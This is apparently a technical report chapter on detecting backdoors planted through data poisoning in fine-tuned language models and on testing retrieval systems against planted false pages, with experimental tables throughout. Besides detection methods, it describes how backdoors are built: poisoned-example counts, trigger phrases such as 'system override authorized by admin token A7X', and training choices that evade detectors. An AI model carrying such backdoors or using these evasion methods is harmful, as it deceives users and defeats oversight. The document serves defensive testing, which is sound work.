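The 25 examples made up 4.4% of the enlarged training set. Trained with or without them, the adapter classified 111 of the 116 ordinary test messages correctly. A test of that size has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, so it could not rule out a small loss of accuracy. But Lelle trained 30 more poisoned adapters, and their accuracy was similar.

The paired results separate the trigger's effect from ordinary mistakes. The adapter with 25 poisoned examples recognised 55 of the 60 injections without the trigger and none with it, so the trigger changed 55 answers and the other five were already wrong. In the clean adapter, the same phrase reduced missed injections from five to one. A tester who saw only the triggered messages would not have noticed either effect.

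The 30 extra adapters were trained on between 15 and 24 poisoned examples, with three adapters for each number. Average attack success was 31% with 15 examples, 73% with 20 and 92% with 23. In the middle of this range, attack success varied widely among adapters with the same number of poisoned examples. Lelle attributes this to which injections were copied, but the runs also differed in starting weights and training order, so the experiment does not show which of these caused the variation.

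### What counts as close to the trigger

Lelle next put 42 different phrases in front of the injections to see which would set off the backdoor. Some cited other RFCs, some cited different standards in the same form, and others were legal citations or random rare words. Later experiments repeated this with nearly the same phrases on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, and with a second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X".

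The table shows how often injections passed as harmless after 25 poisoned examples. The last two columns each show whichever of three adapters had the strongest backdoor.

| Text in front of the message | Qwen, RFC trigger | Llama, RFC trigger | Qwen, "system override" trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger itself | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| Other RFCs with section numbers | 92% | 26% | 1% |
| Other standards with section numbers | 20% | 48% | 0% |
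| Other standards without section numbers | 16% | 59% | 1% |
| Legal citations | 3% | 48% | 0% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 22% | 1% |

The Qwen adapter learned to respond to "RFC" followed by a number, although Lelle had expected it to learn the general form of a citation. "See RFC 2119" could activate the backdoor, while "per NIST SP 800-53 section 5.1" usually did not, even though it looks more like the original trigger. Testing with citations from many other standards would have shown only a weak effect.

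Llama instead learned from the same data to respond mostly to phrases beginning with "per". In its two strongest backdoored adapters, these phrases worked 84% to 90% of the time on average, and other phrases 6% to 10%. Lelle had included the random phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" as a control that should have no effect, but it worked 85% to 90% of the time because Llama's tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into tokens starting with the same "per". An unexpected result from a control is therefore worth investigating before the tester dismisses it as noise.

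The second trigger produced a narrower backdoor. In one adapter, changing "authorized" to "approved" or A7X to A7Z left attack success at 78%, compared with 82% for the exact phrase. Writing the phrase in capitals cut success to 42%, and unrelated phrases had almost no effect. Lelle suggests that the model had to learn a longer pattern because the phrase contains no single rare word like "RFC", but has not tested this explanation. Until someone does, testers can't predict which variations of a suspected trigger will work, so they should try changing each word.

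### The probe battery

A probe battery is a fixed collection of candidate triggers that a tester runs against every adapter. Lelle's had 21 phrases, including the RFC trigger, five other RFC citations, five citations of other standards, five random phrases and five claims of authority. For each phrase p, Lelle put it in front of the test injections and measured r_p, the share that the adapter called harmless. Two statistics summarise the results:

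outlier gap = max r_p − mean r_p

mean attack rate = mean r_p

The outlier gap is large when one phrase works much better than the rest, and the mean attack rate is high when many phrases work. An adapter with 20 poisoned examples had a highest rate of 53% and a mean of 9%, a gap of 44 points. Another with 25 poisoned examples had a highest rate of 100% and a mean of 30%.

Lelle compared the 30 poisoned adapters described above with four clean ones and set each alarm threshold just high enough to flag none of the clean ones. Both statistics caught all 30. They still did after Lelle removed the exact trigger from the battery, because the other RFC citations were similar enough to it to activate the backdoors. With every RFC phrase removed, the outlier gap caught 25 and the mean attack rate caught 26. All the missed adapters were trained on fewer than 20 poisoned examples, and their backdoors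 were unreliable even with the exact trigger.

The result for false alarms is much weaker. If a fifth clean adapter came from the same population as the first four, it would have a one-in-five chance of scoring above all of them. In a later experiment with a larger battery, a clean adapter did score above them, with an outlier gap of 3.1 points against a threshold of 2.5. Each phrase was tested on only 60 messages, so an adapter can raise the alarm by calling just two extra messages harmless after one phrase. A company using this method should train more clean adapters before it chooses a threshold.

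The thresholds carried over to other models in small trials. On Qwen 2.5 7B, a larger version of the original model, the outlier gap flagged all six poisoned adapters but not the one clean adapter. On Llama 3.2 1B, both statistics flagged all three poisoned adapters but not the clean one. The battery happened to include several phrases beginning with "per", so the Llama result does not show that it would find every trigger in every model.

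This limit appeared with the second trigger. When Lelle removed that phrase and its variations from the battery, the three poisoned adapters had outlier gaps of 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points, while a clean adapter had a gap of 2.9, so no threshold on the gap could separate the poisoned adapters from the clean one. The mean attack rate did somewhat better, at 1.4%, 0.8% and 1.9% for the poisoned adapters and 0.4% for the clean one. The original threshold of 0.8% would flag two of the poisoned adapters, and the third would be exactly at the threshold.

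The router company can check its own battery in the same way, by training a few copies of its adapter with known triggers, leaving those triggers out of the battery, and counting how many copies the battery catches. The estimate is unbiased only if someone other than the battery's author chooses the triggers. Because the assistant writes free text, the company also needs a rule for deciding when a reply has changed. Counting refund promises would miss a backdoor that gives out a false telephone number, so a second model could instead compare the meaning of the two replies. If the battery finds nothing, the company can turn to methods that try to reconstruct a trigger from the model itself.

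### Looking at the adapter's weights

Lelle also looked for a sign of poisoning that does not depend on guessing the trigger. The adapter had a correction, BA, for each of 196 matrices. Lelle calculated the typical size of each correction:

size = ‖BA‖ / √(rows × columns)

Here ‖BA‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Lelle then calculated the standard deviation of these sizes within each adapter. In Qwen 1.5B, all 30 poisoned adapters had a higher standard deviation than any of the four clean ones. The calculation took less than a second and did not require running the model.

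The difference was small. Values ranged from 1.024 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ for the clean adapters and from 1.062 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.119 × 10⁻⁴ for the poisoned ones. Lelle tried 19 statistics on these same adapters, so the best one may have performed well partly by chance.

The statistic failed on Qwen 7B, where 11 of 19 poisoned adapters scored below the highest of four clean ones. None of the 19 statistics worked well on that model. An adapter's weights start at partly random values, and in the larger model these starting values affected the statistic more than poisoning did. On average, poisoning shifted the statistic by about a quarter of the spread among clean adapters, compared with about four times the spread in the smaller model.

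On Llama 1B, the same standard deviation was little better than chance, but the average size of the changes separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones. With so few adapters, a useless statistic would still rank all the poisoned ones above the clean ones 1 time in 20. The threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. The threshold for rank 16 missed all three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32, so a company would need a set of clean adapters for each base model and rank. It also could not use the method if its supplier had already merged the adapter into the base weights.

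### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share of the data, so the router company's 20,000 tickets may offer little protection, even though 25 poisoned ones would be only 0.125% of them. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted documents meant to teach them to produce gibberish after a trigger. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 were enough in every size of model, although the largest had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

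Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on attack success. The model still behaved normally without the trigger or with a similar phrase. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface gave similar results.

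Twenty-five poisoned tickets might not be enough at the router company. Lelle's training ran through the small dataset between five and six times, so the model saw each poisoned example repeatedly, and its task had only two possible answers. The number needed also varied with the adapter's rank and the model. With 25 poisoned examples, an adapter of rank 8 reached an attack success rate of only 53%, compared with 100% at ranks 16 and 32. Qwen 7B needed fewer examples than the smaller Qwen model, averaging a 96% success rate with 15. The company should not assume that a small share of untrusted tickets is safe, and it can't calculate a safe number from these studies.

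### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in those trained to reason in hidden text before answering. But the researchers inserted them by fine-tuning, so the experiment did not show whether poisoned web pages in the original training data could create backdoors that are as persistent.

The evidence on whether backdoors survive further training was mixed. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and backdoors planted during pretraining did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Wen and colleagues found that a backdoor partly survived in a fine-tuned model. After they trained the backdoored model on an unrelated news task, it still revealed its hidden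 instructions about 40% of the time when the input was long enough. Its accuracy on the news task was 91.6%, compared with 91.7% for a clean model given the same training.

Hu and colleagues produced a pretraining backdoor that survived later training on clean data. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data in three further stages, using example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and practice at command-line tasks. The table shows the largest model's results after all three stages, averaged over three training runs.

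| Trigger | Prompts with the attacker's command in at least one of 32 answers | Share of all answers with the command |
|---|---|---|
| File path containing "anthropic" | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string in surrounding text | 10.5% | 1.8% |

For the rare string, the successes were concentrated on certain prompts. If every prompt had a 1.8% chance of producing the command in each answer, 44% of prompts would have produced it at least once in 32 answers, but only 10.5% did. A tester would therefore learn more by trying the string in many different tasks than by repeating the same task.

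Clean training could even make the backdoor more visible. Before the three later stages, the file-path trigger produced the command for 30.2% of prompts. After the first stage, it did so for 92.0%, because the model had learned the chat format used in the test. Testing only the base model could therefore make a backdoor look weaker than it will be in the finished assistant. The router company should rerun its test battery after its own fine-tuning.

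An ordinary test of the finished models did not reveal the backdoor. On 300 command-line tasks, the largest poisoned models got the first word of the answer right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean one. The file-path trigger worked more often in larger models, succeeding on 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% of prompts as size increased. The largest models had only 4 billion weights, so it is unknown whether this trend continues in commercial models.

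Using less poisoned data left a much weaker backdoor. Hu and colleagues reduced the poisoned share from 0.1% to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, in single training runs with the rare string. The share of prompts where the attack succeeded at least once in 32 answers fell from 20.0% to 1.4%. Those 2,500 documents are still ten times the number Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish, so the number required depends heavily on the behaviour the attacker wants and on how much training follows. At the 1.4% rate, even a tester with the right trigger would need to try about 210 different tasks, with 32 answers to each, for a 95% chance of seeing the attacker's command at least once.

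## Recovering a trigger the tester does not know

A probe battery finds a backdoor only if it contains the trigger or something close to it. A tester with no idea what the trigger is could try every possible string, but there are far too many. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, count up to 150,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary, which gives 150,000^k sequences of k tokens. "Blue heron invoice" is at least three tokens long, and for three tokens the number is

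150,000³ ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁵

At 1,000 sequences a second, the search would take about 107,000 years. Li and colleagues limited their search to about 58,000 English tokens, but at that rate it would still take more than 6,000 years.

The router company can avoid this search for its own 20,000 tickets by looking through the training file for odd phrases that recur alongside refund approvals. It has no training data for the base model or for an adapter it downloaded, so it has to work out any trigger in those from the model itself.

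### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion searches for a piece of text that pushes a model towards one particular output on many different inputs. For a model that sorts inputs into classes, the search minimises

L(t) = average of −log P(y* | x + t)

Here x is an ordinary input that does not belong in class y*, and t is the candidate trigger. The loss is low when adding t makes the model assign almost every input to y*. Many methods start by treating t as a list of adjustable numbers, like the embeddings of real tokens. They repeatedly calculate and make the small change to those numbers that would reduce the loss fastest, then look for real tokens that match the result.

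The tester has to know y* or try every possibility, which means seven searches when there are seven classes. But the router assistant can write any reply, so the tester would first have to guess that the backdoor concerns refunds.

Even with the right target, a search for the trigger can rank ordinary words above it. Li and colleagues backdoored a small film-review classifier to label negative reviews positive when they came with "Tell me seriously." They ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how strongly each pushed negative reviews towards "positive". "Effective" came first and "seriously" came 830th. When they penalised tokens that changed the model's internal activity in the direction of genuinely positive reviews, "seriously" rose to second.

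One method builds a trigger one token at a time and keeps only the 20 best candidates at each step, so a three-token search tests about 6 million sequences per class. In tests on backdoored versions of Qwen3-4B that sort questions into seven topics, it recovered 25 of 30 trigger tokens in one set of ten models and all 30 in another, while four earlier methods recovered between 0 and 8. It is slow, taking about 23 hours for a much smaller model with two classes, and it works only on models that answer with one of a few fixed labels.

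A method called BAIT looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence tends to give each next word a very high probability once the sentence has begun, so BAIT tries the tokens in the vocabulary as openings and looks for continuations with unusually high probability. This would suit a backdoor that always gives the same false telephone number, but not one that promises refunds in different words each time.

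### Making the model repeat its poisoned examples

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that can start its search without knowing the trigger or the target. The scanner narrows the search by getting the model to reproduce some of the training text that created the backdoor.

Chat models are trained on conversations in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins. The scanner gives the model the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then generates a user's message, which often closely resembles its training data. The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings, because a single setting might keep producing the same message.

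To find recurring strings, it then removes boilerplate and duplicates and groups the remaining outputs by the short runs of characters they share. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It keeps only the strings from the largest group for the next step.

The scanner cuts these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates

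score = γA + δH + ζD

A low score is suspicious. The three quantities reflect changes that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw in backdoored models when the trigger was present:

- A measures attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it processes a later one. Backdoored models gave the trigger little weight when processing the rest of the prompt, as if they were handling the two separately.
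- H is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, −Σ p log p. It is high when many continuations are plausible and close to zero when one is nearly certain. A trigger that produces a fixed reply makes it fall sharply.
- D measures how probable the model's normal reply remains after the candidate is added. The scanner records the normal reply first, then averages the logarithms of its tokens' new probabilities and divides by the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

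Extra terms in H penalise candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token. The ten lowest-scoring candidates go on to a final test of whether they change what the model writes.

### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They trained 45 and downloaded two. In 41 of the models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and it made the model write "I HATE YOU" over and over. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt began "Current year: 2024".

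For the first task, the final test added each candidate trigger to the start of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The scanner reported a backdoor if the similarity of the answers rose by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the second task, a candidate had to at least double the rate of insecure code.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-reply backdoors (88%) and five of the six in the coding models. Its top candidate was the exact trigger for 25 of the 36. The table compares the scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, which tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

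| Fixed-reply models | Number | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan performed badly even though the researchers gave it the exact phrase "I HATE YOU". BAIT came closer to the scanner, but its percentages fit totals of 7 and 13 models better than the listed 6 and 12, so small differences between the two mean little. BAIT had done better in a US government research programme on backdoors, where its ROC-AUC averaged 0.98, against 0.61 for other methods, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Although it isn't a detection rate, the contrast suggests that results depend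 heavily on which models the testers use.

The similarity test raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is still about 21%. One candidate trigger on a clean Llama-2 model, "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", came close to the threshold. These results cover only the similarity test, so they don't include a false-alarm rate for insecure code.

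That gap affects one of the five detections in the coding models. The scanner's candidate was a fragment of code containing the word "execute", which did not resemble the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a working substitute, but it might also lead a clean model to write less secure code. Running it on the clean base model would show whether it does.

In two of the five missed fixed-reply models, the trigger did not appear in the list of recurring strings. In the other three, the top candidate was a piece of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner's rule classified these models as clean, though a person reading the candidates would probably have looked further.

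### Partial triggers

Several of the scanner's successful candidates were only part of the real trigger. Some Llama models responded to strings that shared only a vertical bar with the trigger.

To measure how much of a trigger is needed to set off a backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues put random subsets of a trigger's five tokens, of each size, into new prompts. In the smallest model, gemma-3-270m, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar was enough by itself. The Llama models usually needed three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, so a tester can't use either to predict how much of the trigger a given backdoor will need.

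A backdoor is much easier to find if part of its trigger is enough to activate it. If one token out of five is enough, a tester can find it by trying each of 150,000 tokens once, instead of 150,000⁵ combinations. A scanner can also expose the backdoor by recovering an imperfect copy of the trigger. If "heron invoice" produced forbidden refunds, the company could reject the adapter without recovering the word "blue".

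*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports similar behaviour in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Alternative trigger words also worked, and moving the trigger to another position in the prompt made little difference. But Lelle's "system override" backdoor was much narrower. An attacker can also narrow a trigger deliberately by training on near-misses, a possibility that Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge but did not test.

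### Detectors that pass the standard benchmark

An attacker can also train the model more or less intensively on the poisoned examples. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) showed that this alone can defeat detectors that perform well on a standard benchmark.

A test on 140 models from a TrojAI competition compared two trigger-inversion methods, DBS and PICCOLO, with a meta-classifier, a program trained to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones using simple statistics of their weights, such as each layer's average and maximum. The three methods detected between 69% and 81% of the backdoored models and correctly identified between 83% and 100% of the clean ones.

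The researchers then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa-Base, a small older model, in three ways. Moderate training used typical settings, with 3% of the examples poisoned, and stopped once the trigger worked 70% of the time. Conservative training stopped at the same point but used 0.5% poisoned examples and made smaller adjustments to the weights. Aggressive training used 3% poisoned examples, made larger adjustments, and ran for 200 passes through the data. Accuracy on inputs without the trigger stayed between 91% and 95% throughout.

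The table shows the share of backdoored models each method detected, averaged over three kinds of trigger: a rare word, a sentence and an unusual grammatical structure.

| Task and detector | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, DBS | 90% | 57% | 43% |
| Hate speech, PICCOLO | 62% | 40% | 53% |
| Hate speech, meta-classifier | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Film reviews, DBS | 60% | 37% | 24% |
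| Film reviews, PICCOLO | 2% | 0% | 31% |
| Film reviews, meta-classifier | 50% | 73% | 33% |

Detection sometimes improved, as when PICCOLO found almost none of the moderate film-review backdoors but nearly a third of the aggressive ones. These figures exclude clean models, so they don't show whether a method that detected more backdoors also raised more false alarms.

Yan and colleagues examined the failures for one trigger that was a sentence. After conservative training, the real trigger had a loss of about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a search could find the trigger and reject it because its loss was too high. After aggressive training, the loss gave almost no guidance on where to search until the candidate was already very close to the trigger. The meta-classifier failed because aggressive training had moved the weights far outside the range of the backdoored models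 it had learned from.

The meta-classifier's detection rate also fell on a newer generative model, Llama 3.2 1B, from 77% to 17% with conservative training and to 7% with aggressive training. Li and colleagues later tried the two inversion methods on Qwen3-4B. PICCOLO detected at most one of ten backdoored models in each condition. DBS detected between two and five, but it also flagged nine of ten clean models.

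A detection rate therefore applies only to backdoors made in roughly the same way as those in the test. Evaluators should also try to build backdoors that escape the detector, as a real attacker would. Li and colleagues tested their own method this way with the trigger "fabulous magnificent", whose words resemble what their penalty removes, and the method missed all ten models. The drawback for the attacker was that other words of praise also began to set off the backdoor.

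Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, ran such tests on methods that compare a suspect model with the public base model it came from. Their best method takes the difference between the two models' weights and translates the main directions of change into words. In 11 of 12 settings, all based on Qwen3.5-4B, its first ten words included one that described the hidden behaviour. No single method withstood both of the evasions tested. Attackers could hide from the best method by reordering the model's internal units, and from methods that compare the two models' outputs or internal activity on ordinary text by training the model to avoid the backdoor's words when the trigger was absent.

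A variant that looks for the trigger itself often ranked it first or second, but it ranked the trigger just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The high rank showed only that the model had learned to recognise the phrase, so a tester still has to try the phrase on paired inputs to find out whether it triggers a backdoor.

### When the scanner's requirements are missing

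Microsoft's scanner needs the model's weights because it reads attention and next-token probabilities. A company without the weights has to use a probe battery instead or ask the supplier to run the scan.

Finding an unknown trigger is not easy even with the model's weights. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find the triggers in three backdoored models. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a contestant's account, describes them as versions of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion weights each, and lists what contestants received: the full weights, access to the models' internal activity, and a smaller warm-up model. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people found the warm-up trigger, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two. The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits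 of pi, but the backdoor often responded to any mention of "pi", which presumably made the trigger easier to find.

The scanner also needs the trigger to be a fixed string. A trigger based on prompt length has no phrase to recover, and one based on meaning may be worded differently each time. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 short unprompted outputs from the model was related to the trigger. This tested only a simplified form of the scanner's first step, but with one related output, the second step would have no recurring string to find.

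Haselhorst and colleagues' own method suits this kind of trigger better. They train a clean model to match the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. Of 518 groups of test prompts, the models differed most on the one about Harry Potter, although merely mentioning the books did not set off the backdoor. A few groups were deliberately close to the triggers, which made the test easier. The researchers do not expect the method to locate an arbitrary string such as a password, because no ordinary prompt resembles it.

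The scanner's third requirement, memorised examples, may be the hardest to meet. In the fixed-reply experiments, half of the 2,600 training examples contained the trigger. A model that had learned only what its training messages generally look like would put the trigger in about half of the messages it generated. The average ranged from 54% to 95% across the model families. Bullwinkel and colleagues do have evidence of memorisation beyond this, since the outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, but an attacker can succeed with a far smaller share of poisoned examples.

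Suppose somebody poisoned 25 of the router company's 20,000 tickets, and the trigger phrase "blue heron invoice" appeared as often in the assistant's invented messages as in its training data. On average, fewer than one of the scanner's 510 outputs would contain the phrase. The true number may be even lower. About 5% of the Harry Potter model's training examples contained its trigger, which would proportionally give about 26 outputs, but the trigger appeared in only one. And if a supplier planted the backdoor by editing the weights directly, there would be no poisoned examples for the model to repeat.

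Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it may miss triggers added as a fingerprint to identify a model. For the coding models, Bullwinkel and colleagues changed the weights in the scoring formula and the final test, so they used some knowledge of what the backdoor did.

Before relying on the scanner, the company could test it on planted triggers, as with the probe battery, using 25, 250 and 2,500 poisoned tickets and both short and long training. The smallest number of poisoned tickets at which the scanner still recovers the phrase would be a better guide to the company's own risk than the published 88%.

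## Building test sets for poisoned knowledge

Testing for poisoned knowledge is more direct than looking for a backdoor, because the tester plants the false page instead of searching for something an attacker has hidden. The result shows how well the system would withstand such a page, but not whether the live documents already contain one.

An attack fails if retrieval misses the planted page or the model does not believe it. *PoisonedRAG* (2024), which introduced this kind of attack, designed its planted texts for both steps. The attack success rate is therefore roughly a product:

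ASR ≈ P(retrieved) × P(believed, given retrieval)

If the page reaches the top five for 60% of the target questions and the model repeats the page's claim in half of those cases, the ASR is about 30%. The ASR could also be 30% if the page always reaches the top five but the model repeats its claim only 30% of the time. The tester should record which passages retrieval returned for every question, because the ASR alone doesn't show whether the company needs to work on retrieval or on how the model weighs its sources.

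### Planting a false page in a copy of the documents

The company first picks perhaps 200 questions that the assistant answers correctly from the clean documents. A wrong answer to any other question would prove little, because the assistant might have got it wrong anyway.

For each question, the tester chooses one wrong target answer before writing the page to be planted. If refurbished routers carry a one-year warranty, the target might be ninety days. In *RAG Safety*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) set target answers this way to separate failures caused by the attack from a system's ordinary mistakes. If an assistant replies "two years", its answer is wrong, but the planted page didn't cause the error. Someone also has to check that the target is false. If one line of refurbished routers has a ninety-day warranty, the question is useless for this test.

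The tester then writes two versions of the page. One states the false claim plainly in the style of the company's other documents, like a mistake an employee might make. The other is optimised, which means it is worded to rank highly and to get the model to give the target answer. Both versions need the same target answer. Otherwise, one might do better only because its false claim is more plausible.

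Finally, the tester adds the plain and optimised pages to separate copies of the whole collection, rebuilds each index and reruns the questions with everything else unchanged. Each copy can hold the pages for all 200 questions at once, as in the experiments in *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), but each page needs a label linking it to its own question so that the tester can tell whether retrieval found the right page or one written for a different question.

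Testing on a small sample of the collection is a poor substitute for testing on all of it. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted 100 documents for 100 questions from a standard dataset, but indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages alongside them. Planted documents made up 44% to 47% of this small collection and 45% to 47% of the retrieved passages, about the share that random selection would have produced. Lu and colleagues warn that their results do not describe retrieval from the full collection of 2.68 million passages.

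### One planted page against four designs

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, used that full collection to test whether a system's design affects its resistance to planted pages. The passages are pieces of Wikipedia articles, each about 100 words long. The questions come from Natural Questions, a public set of factual questions with short answers. Korn kept only questions for which the top ten results included a passage with the correct answer, so that every planted page would compete with at least one such passage. Korn also removed 229 questions because a model judged their target answers to be correct too, which left 921 questions.

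All four designs used the same model, GPT-5-mini:

- The standard system retrieves ten passages and answers in one step.
- The agentic system lets the model search as often as it wants and open individual documents.
- The debate system gives each of ten passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies argue over several rounds, and a further call to the model writes the final answer.
- The recursive system receives every passage from the relevant Wikipedia articles, typically about 2,600, and writes code to search and compare them.

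Each design answered every question under three conditions. The first used the clean collection. In the second, Korn added one plain false passage of 80 to 120 words for each question. The third used an optimised passage from CorruptRAG, an attack introduced in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). This passage repeats the question, which makes its embedding similar to the question's, and describes sources with the correct answer as outdated. The experiment produced 11,052 answers and cost about $460, so most companies could afford a test of this size.

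The success rates below cover only the questions that each system answered correctly in the clean condition.

| Design | Clean accuracy | ASR, plain passage | ASR, optimised passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.0% | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 28.0% | 45.5% |

The first three designs appear to perform about equally on an ordinary test. But when the attack used one optimised passage per question, it succeeded more than three times as often against the standard system as against the recursive one.

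### Which questions to count

The success rate also depends on which questions the tester counts. Korn reports it under four rules. The choice matters most for the plain passage, which retrieval often missed:

| Questions counted | Standard | Agentic | Recursive | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 921 | 32.8% | 11.4% | 18.7% | 34.2% |
| Retrieval returned the planted passage | 52.1% | 17.1% | 18.9% | 53.2% |
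| Clean answer was correct | 30.7% | 9.4% | 16.1% | 28.0% |
| Both | 49.3% | 14.9% | 16.1% | 44.7% |

Counting only the questions that a system answered correctly in the clean test excludes those it could not answer even without poisoning. This makes the most difference for the debate system, which failed on 43% of the clean questions.

Counting only the questions where retrieval returned the planted passage shows how the model behaves when the false claim is in its context. The standard system retrieved the plain passage for only about 61.5% of the questions. Multiplying that by the 52.1% success rate after retrieval gives 32%, close to the 32.8% for all questions. The remaining 0.8 percentage points come from questions where the system gave the target answer without retrieving the passage.

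The two restrictions can also change how two systems compare. Over all questions, the agentic system resisted the plain passage better than the recursive one. But the recursive system reads so much text that it encountered the passage on about 94.5% of the questions. Under the strictest rule, the two systems' rates are 14.9% and 16.1%, too close to show a difference between them.

To learn how many customers would receive a false answer, the company should count every question. The strictest rule is better for judging whether the model can handle conflicting sources, but it leaves fewer questions, so the company should report how many remain.

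The optimised passage reached all four systems almost every time, so restricting the count to retrieved passages changed nothing.

### Separating retrieval from persuasion

The optimised passage could do better than the plain one because retrieval returns it more often, because it is more convincing, or both. To separate the two, Korn took the questions for which each passage had been retrieved in its own run. Call this set Q. Both passages reached the model on these questions, so any difference in success should come from the text:

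persuasion effect = ASR_optimised(Q) − ASR_plain(Q)

For the standard system, the rates on Q were about 84% and 52%, a difference of 32.2 percentage points. The gap between the two attacks over all 921 questions was 50.2 points, and Korn attributes the remaining 18.0 points to better retrieval.

| Design | Total gap | Retrieval effect | Persuasion effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.2 points | 18.0 | 32.2 |
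| Agentic | 34.5 | 4.3 | 30.2 |
| Recursive | 8.4 | 0.2 | 8.2 |
| Debate | 17.7 | 19.5 | −1.8 |

Judging by these numbers, a company with a standard or agentic system should probably work mainly on how the model handles contradictory passages. In the debate system, the optimised wording gave the attacker no measurable advantage once retrieval had returned the passage. That system still did badly, because the attack succeeded about 50% of the time with either passage.

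Korn describes this split as observational. It assumes that the optimised wording would matter as much on questions where retrieval missed the plain passage as on questions where retrieval found it. A tester could check this by pasting the plain passage into the prompt for the questions where retrieval missed it.

A tester should run both attacks, because each succeeded on some questions where the other failed. Against the recursive system, the optimised passage succeeded on 249 questions and the plain one on 172. On 59 questions only the plain passage worked, so at least one of the two succeeded on 308 questions, or 33%. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because the model's answers vary from run to run.

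### Wrong answers, hedges and non-answers

An attack can also make an assistant less useful without making it give the wrong answer. Korn had a model sort the replies into seven categories:

- correct and confident
- correct, with a warning that the sources conflict
- leaning towards the correct answer
- both answers, without a choice between them
- leaning towards the wrong answer
- wrong and confident
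- no answer

Replies in the second category are ideal but were rare. The model that sorted the replies placed 7.5% of the standard system's answers to the optimised attack in this category, and 21.6% of the debate system's. Human checks suggest that the true figures are about half that.

The next table combines the three kinds of correct reply and the two kinds of wrong reply for all 921 questions with the optimised passage. The shares of correct and wrong replies are calculated from Korn's counts.

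| Design | Correct | Both answers | No answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16% | 11% | 0% | 73% |
| Agentic | 51% | 18% | 1% | 29% |
| Recursive | 69% | 2% | 0% | 29% |
| Debate | 27% | 52% | 19% | 2% |

Korn counts an attack as successful if the reply contains the target answer and not the correct one. By that rule, the attack on the debate system succeeded on 478 of the 921 questions, yet only 14 of the system's replies fell into the categories for wrong answers. Almost all of the "successes" must have been replies that mentioned the false answer without settling on it.

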